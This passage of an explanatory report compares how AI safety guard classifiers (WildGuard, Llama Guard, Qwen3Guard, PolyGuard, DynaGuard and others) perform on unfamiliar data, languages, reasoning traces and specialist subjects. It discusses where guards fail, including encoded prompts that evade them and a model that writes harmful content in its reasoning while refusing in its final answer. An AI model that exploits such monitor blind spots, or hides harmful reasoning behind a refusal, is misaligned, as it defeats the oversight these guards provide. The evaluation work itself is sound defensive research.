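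A comparison from October 2026 avoids this difficulty by training the same kind of guard on three datasets. ARBITER writes out the most plausible harmless and harmful readings of a prompt and then chooses between them. These are its F1 scores on prompts, as given by Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*:

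| Training data | WildGuardMix test | Aegis 2.0 test | ToxicChat test |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 89.10 | 81.85 | 67.98 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 84.23 | 87.23 | 71.81 |
| ToxicChat | 73.39 | 78.86 | 82.30 |

On every test, the version of ARBITER trained on the matching data scores best. The version trained on WildGuardMix scores 21.1 points lower on ToxicChat, a collection of real users' messages to a chatbot, than on its own test. But even the version trained on ToxicChat reaches only 82.30 there, so about 7 of those points probably come from ToxicChat being a harder test and the other 14 from training on different data.

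Some of that loss may come from different definitions of harm rather than missing subjects. If ToxicChat's annotators flagged a crude joke that WildGuardMix's rules allow, a guard could score lower for applying the rules it had learned. The loss is smaller on Aegis 2.0, at 5.4 points below the version trained on that dataset. One possible reason is that WildGuardMix contains prompts from the first Aegis dataset.

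The result doesn't seem specific to ARBITER. Islam and colleagues also trained a faster guard, LR-Guard, which does the same reasoning in its internal states. All three versions used the same Llama model but different training data. Over three training runs, the WildGuardMix version averaged 88.87 on the WildGuardMix test, 82.28 on Aegis 2.0 and 69.25 on ToxicChat.

### Familiar and held-out sources in GuardZoo

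Mo and colleagues ran a larger transfer test with GuardZoo. They set aside every sample from ToxicChat and from OpenAI's moderation dataset, 6,663 in total. They used 80% of the samples from the other seven sources to fine-tune existing guards and 20% to test them. WildGuardMix, BeaverTails and Aegis 2.0 supplied about four-fifths of the samples from those seven sources.

| Fine-tuned guard | Accuracy, familiar sources | F1, familiar sources | Accuracy, held-out sources | F1, held-out sources |
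|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 88.99% | 91.26 | 81.45% | 36.94 |
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 89.17% | 91.38 | 83.13% | 46.43 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 88.20% | 90.46 | 84.77% | 66.11 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 88.58% | 90.88 | 83.88% | 65.64 |

Qwen3Guard-8B lost 54 points of F1 but less than 8 points of accuracy. Both figures can be right because F1 gives no credit for correctly passing safe items, while accuracy does. If $A$ is the accuracy, the unsafe items that the guard caught, as a share of all items, are

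$$TP = \frac{F_1\,(1-A)}{2\,(1-F_1)}$$

For Qwen3Guard-8B on the held-out sources, this is 5.4%. Even if all its errors were missed unsafe items, at most 24.0% of the items could be unsafe. ShieldGemma-9B correctly flagged 15.4% of all items as unsafe, so the unsafe share must be at least that high. The same method gives an unsafe share of around 60% for the familiar sources.

A guard that never flagged anything would therefore have scored between 76% and 85% accuracy on the held-out sources, so Qwen3Guard-8B's 81.45% is a poor measure of its ability to find harm. It caught somewhere between 23% and 35% of the unsafe items.

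The change in the unsafe share also lowers F1 by itself. If $u$ is the unsafe share, $R$ the recall and $f$ the share of safe items that the guard wrongly flags, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2uR}{uR + u + (1-u)f}$$

With 60% of items unsafe, Qwen3Guard-8B's scores on familiar data imply a recall of about 96% and a false-alarm rate of about 21%. With the same rates but only 20% of items unsafe, F1 would fall from 91 to about 68. The same calculation for Llama Guard 3 8B gives about 69. Other unsafe shares within the possible range give values from about 59 to 77.

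Llama Guard's held-out F1 of 66.11 is therefore close to what the change in the mixture would produce. But the model didn't transfer perfectly. At a 20% unsafe share, its recall fell from about 93% to 74%, though fewer false alarms kept its F1 from falling further.

Qwen3Guard-8B's F1 of 36.94 is far too low for the mixture to explain. At the same assumed share, its recall fell to about 27% and its false-alarm rate to 5%, so it rarely flagged anything unfamiliar. A lower threshold might recover some of the missed items. The held-out comparison covers only fine-tuned guards, so it doesn't show whether fine-tuning on the familiar sources made Qwen3Guard worse at detecting other kinds of harm.

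Fine-tuned guards were also much worse at identifying the type of harm on held-out sources. Averaged over GuardZoo's categories, Qwen3Guard-8B's F1 fell from 70.54 on familiar sources to 19.23 on held-out ones, and Llama Guard's fell from 68.80 to 28.93. Such errors matter for a company that sends threats of violence and signs of self-harm to different teams.

### Public and novel prompts

The two held-out sources in GuardZoo were public datasets from 2023, so a guard's original developers could have trained on them. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, reduced that risk by writing 145 new prompts. Young tested ten guards on these and on 1,300 public prompts in November 2025, and listed the two accuracies separately for nine of them. The table shows six:

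| Guard | Public prompts | Novel prompts | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | −57.2 |
| WildGuard | 87.1% | 41.5% | −45.6 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | −37.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | −26.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | −9.9 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | −6.5 |

Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts and the largest drop on the new ones, 57.2 points. Young suggests that some guards may have been trained on the public prompts, but acknowledges that the results can't prove it. The harm in the new prompts was also less obvious, so a guard that had never been trained on the public prompts could still do much worse on the new ones.

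Anyone could check WildGuard for this kind of contamination, because its training data can be searched. An exact match with a test prompt would show that the guard was trained on that prompt, and a close paraphrase would be weaker evidence. Outsiders can't run the same check on Qwen3Guard, because its developers trained it on in-house data.

The share of harmless prompts also affects this comparison. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 novel ones. Llama Guard 3 8B passed 97% of harmless prompts but caught 22% of harmful ones, so the smaller share of harmless prompts would alone have lowered its accuracy by about 24 points, which is nearly all of its drop.

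The change in the mixture of harmful and harmless prompts explains little of the drop in accuracy for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard. Qwen3Guard was right about 91% of the time on both harmful and harmless public prompts, so changing the mixture makes almost no difference to its accuracy. For WildGuard, the change in mixture accounts for only about 2 of the 46 points.

A small drop doesn't necessarily mean that a guard model works well. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B lost the least, but it was right only about half the time on both sets. Llama Guard 3 1B scored best on the novel prompts, but it wrongly flagged 36% of harmless prompts across the whole test.

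The test was small, and Young warns that it may favour attack styles the author expected to work. Young also withheld detailed templates for the novel prompts to prevent misuse, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether all the "harmful" labels are fair. Still, a guard that catches most harmful public prompts but misses most harmful new ones recognises a narrower range of harm than its benchmark score suggests.

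### Responses and reasoning traces

Wu and colleagues tested guards on reasoning traces, which the older datasets don't contain. They gave 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese to four reasoning models: two ordinary versions of Qwen and Gemma models, and two versions modified to suppress refusals. After removing incomplete outputs, they had 5,000 combinations of prompt, reasoning trace and final response. Three other language models labelled each part by majority vote.

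A model can describe how to do something harmful in its reasoning and then refuse in its answer. A guard that reads only the answer will miss this. But a model can also mention a danger in its reasoning while explaining why it should refuse, so a guard that flags all reasoning that discusses harm will flag some that is harmless.

The table gives F1 on TRACE, the resulting benchmark, for six of the 18 guards:

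| Guard | Listed training examples | Prompts | Final responses | Reasoning traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | 13,997 | 39.91 | 34.69 | 24.34 |
| WildGuard | 86,759 | 86.37 | 69.86 | 59.63 |
| PolyGuard 0.5B | 1.91 million | 83.53 | 68.68 | 65.91 |
| PolyGuard 8B | 1.91 million | 91.17 | 84.15 | 82.57 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 1.19 million | 88.43 | 83.64 | 75.73 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 2.80 million | 88.27 | 86.11 | 84.26 |

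WildGuard did almost as well as the newer guards on prompts, but its score was 27 points lower on reasoning traces than on prompts. The share of unsafe items, which was 57% for prompts and 46% for traces, can explain very little of that drop. For a guard with a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, this change in share would lower F1 by about two points.

Guard models trained on more data generally did better. YuFeng-XGuard-8B and Qwen3Guard-8B started from the same base model, and the one trained on more than twice as many examples scored 8.5 points higher on traces. Wu and colleagues call this suggestive, because the two models may also have differed in data quality, labelling and training method.

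PolyGuard is better evidence about reuse, because most of its examples come from WildGuardMix. PolyGuard 8B still beat WildGuard by 23 points on reasoning traces, so a guard built from WildGuardMix need not fail on them. The two guards also have different base models, and the model matters a lot, since the two sizes of PolyGuard performed very differently with the same training data.

The labels may explain part of the ranking. One of the three labelling models is from Alibaba's Qwen family, and PolyGuard, Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard are all built on Qwen models. If Qwen models tend to classify borderline cases the same way, these guards would gain a few points over WildGuard, which is built on a Mistral model. This is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since the other two labelling models came from different developers.

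A high F1 can also be misleading when every guard does badly. On prompts that TRACE disguises by encoding them, WildGuard scored zero and both sizes of ShieldGemma scored 47.32. The two ShieldGemma models also had identical scores on the accompanying traces and responses. Their scores would match like this if both models flagged everything, which would make them useless as guards.

### More languages

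A guard trained on English data doesn't always fail in other languages. WildGuard, trained on the English dataset WildGuardMix, had an F1 of 86.67 on TRACE's Chinese prompts and 86.29 on its English ones. Its Mistral base model had presumably learned enough Chinese in pretraining for the English safety training to carry over. The prompts in the two languages weren't translations of each other, so the near-equal scores don't prove that WildGuard works equally well in both.

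Other guards do much worse. Kumar and colleagues tested several on MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts in multiple languages. MD-Judge's F1 fell from 91.21 in English to 38.47 in the other languages, while Llama Guard 3's fell only from 79.92 to 78.14. For these scores, prompts count as unsafe if they meet Llama Guard's definitions of harm, which may help Llama Guard 3 somewhat.

PolyGuardMix, the translated dataset, was meant to solve this problem. On the test that Kumar and colleagues made from WildGuardMix, the 7-billion-parameter PolyGuard had an F1 of 87.12 on prompts, 19 points above Llama Guard 3. Its lead was much smaller on outside tests in English and other languages, where it averaged 74.88, compared with 70.54 for the best of the other guards.

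On XSafety, another multilingual test, PolyGuard scored 72.07 in English and only 35.33 in the other languages, where Google's moderation service scored 41.84. Kumar and colleagues suspect that XSafety's short prompts partly explain the low score, since PolyGuard was trained on longer examples. But PolyGuard scored twice as high in English on the same test, so language must matter too.

Translating a dataset doesn't change its subjects. The most common harms in WildGuardMix are non-violent crime and hate, while in the real conversations that Kumar and colleagues added from public chat logs, they are sex crimes and sexual content. Translating a prompt about an American tax form into Hindi won't teach a guard model about the scams common in India. *PL-Guard* (2025), a study of safety in Polish, notes PolyGuard's heavy use of machine translation and argues that large gaps remain for languages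 such as Polish.

### Specialist subjects

A harmful request can look harmless to anyone who doesn't know the field. In finance, a "haircut" is a reduction in the value assigned to an asset to allow for risk, so asking how to hide large haircuts is asking how to mislead people about that risk. *ExpGuard* uses this example to explain why general-purpose guard models miss harm in technical language.

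The researchers collected 2,646 technical terms in finance, medicine and law from Wikipedia. GPT-4o wrote harmful prompts around each term, and harmless ones came from the articles. Three language models then labelled each example with a harm category or as harmless. The researchers kept an example only if at least two models gave it the same label and that label matched what the researchers had asked for.

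On the resulting test, ExpGuard had an F1 of 93.3 on prompts and 92.7 on responses. WildGuard scored 84.4 and 77.4, and did worst on medical responses, at 62.8. ExpGuard had an advantage because its training examples came from the same process as the test. Specialists checked only the financial part of the test. These specialists were co-authors who worked in banking, and they agreed closely with the models' labels, but that doesn't guarantee that the medical and legal labels are equally good.

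The researchers also retrained ExpGuard with parts of the data removed, which gives a better idea of what the new examples contributed:

| Training data | Specialist prompts | Specialist responses | Public tests, prompts | Public tests, responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 93.3 | 92.7 | 85.7 | 78.5 |
| Without specialist examples | 85.3 | 92.0 | 85.1 | 77.9 |
| Without human-written examples | 93.4 | 92.3 | 81.3 | 73.9 |

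The specialist examples raised F1 by 8 points on specialist prompts but by less than a point on specialist responses. Most of ExpGuard's 15-point lead over WildGuard on responses must therefore come from something else, such as its base model or its general data.

The human-written examples came from HH-RLHF and Aegis 2.0. They did not improve scores on specialist prompts but added more than 4 points on the public tests. One of those tests was made from Aegis 2.0, so part of the gain may come from training and testing on the same source. The old data still seems useful for general moderation.

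Some developers start from written rules rather than technical terms. *Poly-Guard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 150 policy documents, such as the EU AI Act, companies' codes of conduct and guidance from bar associations. This benchmark is unrelated to Kumar and colleagues' PolyGuard. A software agent gathered the documents, GPT-4o extracted more than 1,000 rules from them, and models with weak safety training wrote examples that broke each rule. The team then had each of these examples rewritten as a harmless one on the same topic.

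WildGuard's F1 on this benchmark ranged from 86.5 for finance to 55.0 for computer code. None of the 19 guards scored above 64.0 on code. WildGuard's strong result on finance is surprising, since WildGuardMix has little specialist material, but it may be because financial crime often looks like ordinary fraud. A subject's absence from the list of categories evidently doesn't reliably predict how well a guard will do on it.

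A guard can also score low because it applies different rules from the benchmark. WildGuard caught 72.7% of the violations of the EU AI Act but had an F1 of only 56.6, which implies that more than half of its flags were wrong. Its training had not covered which uses of AI European law forbids. Kang and colleagues tested existing guards rather than training one on the new examples, so their benchmark measures the gap but not how much training on such data would narrow it.

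Newer guard models can also do worse than older ones in some areas. From Llama Guard 3 to Llama Guard 4, F1 rose from 13.8 to 39.0 on code but fell from 32.7 to 6.0 on rules from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

### Guards that read a policy

No training set can cover every rule a chatbot might need to follow. An airline might need to stop its chatbot from promising refunds, even though refunds aren't harmful in general. In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) trained guard models to read a policy along with the conversation and decide whether the chatbot has broken any of the policy's rules.

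The training data started with about 500 handwritten rules. Language models expanded these to 5,000, which were combined into 40,000 policies. Language models also wrote conversations in which a chatbot followed or broke each policy. GPT-4o then checked each conversation against one rule at a time, because models judge single rules more reliably than long lists. A conversation was labeled as breaking the policy if it broke any rule. People who reviewed 743 of the harder examples agreed with 92.6% of the labels.

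DynaGuard-8B scored 73.1 on the accompanying test, DynaBench, compared with 20.9 for WildGuard and 13.1 for Llama Guard 3. Most of this gap reflects the task rather than poor coverage of harm, because WildGuard was built to detect harmful content, not violations of rules such as "do not give discounts."

Hoover and colleagues trained a smaller model on different mixtures to separate the effects of old and new data. "Safety data" here means examples from WildGuardMix, BeaverTails, ToxicChat and Aegis 2.0, converted into simple policies. Each row used the same number of examples:

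| Training data | WildGuardMix test | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 41.0 | 26.7 |
| Safety data | 79.6 | 33.3 |
| DynaBench data | 68.0 | 75.4 |
| Half of each | 77.2 | 66.7 |

Training on the safety data added fewer than 7 points on DynaBench, which tests unfamiliar policies. Training on the DynaBench data, which contains no standard safety categories, raised F1 on the WildGuardMix test by 27 points. Learning to compare a conversation with written rules seems to transfer better than learning a fixed set of harms. The safety data added another 11.6 points on the WildGuardMix test, though some of its training examples came from the same source as the test.

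Policy-reading guards can also resolve disagreements between datasets. A company that doesn't regard encouraging a demonstration as violence can say so in its policy instead of accepting BeaverTails' rule. But this works only if the guard follows the written policy over what it learned in training. A guard trained on BeaverTails examples with the policy "Do not print harmful content" may still learn to treat talk of protest as harmful.

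DynaBench also covers longer conversations, and those in its test have a median of three turns. It includes a few rules about using tools but mostly judges what a chatbot says. GuardZoo offers more direct evidence about agents. Mo and colleagues trained a guard with 600 million parameters only on categories of agent misbehaviour. It scored 94.37 on those categories, compared with 80.64 for a guard of the same size trained on everything. Both scores are on familiar sources, so they don't show how either guard would handle an agent with unfamiliar tools.

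### How much of the new data is old

Most of these remedies add new examples to the old datasets instead of replacing them:

| Dataset or guard | Share of training examples from older safety datasets | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| PolyGuardMix | 77% | WildGuardMix |
| ExpGuard | 49% | HH-RLHF, Aegis 2.0 |
| DynaGuard, fine-tuning stage | 50% | WildGuardMix, BeaverTails, ToxicChat, Aegis 2.0 |

Poly-Guard, the benchmark built from policy documents, is the exception, because its examples are based on newly collected rules. The language models that wrote and rewrote those examples may still have learned from older safety data.

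Another way to get more variety is to draw on the original datasets that later ones reuse. Li and colleagues built a general-purpose collection this way, and it scored more than three times as high for variety as OpenThoughts3, a dataset about twice its size. But they measured only the variety of the instructions and didn't train a guard model on them, so the effect on safety is unknown.

For safety data, this method would remove repeated prompts and let developers write new responses with current models. It couldn't supply Polish scams, agents' actions or reasoning traces, because the original sources don't contain them. Someone would have to collect those separately and keep some out of training to test the next guard model.
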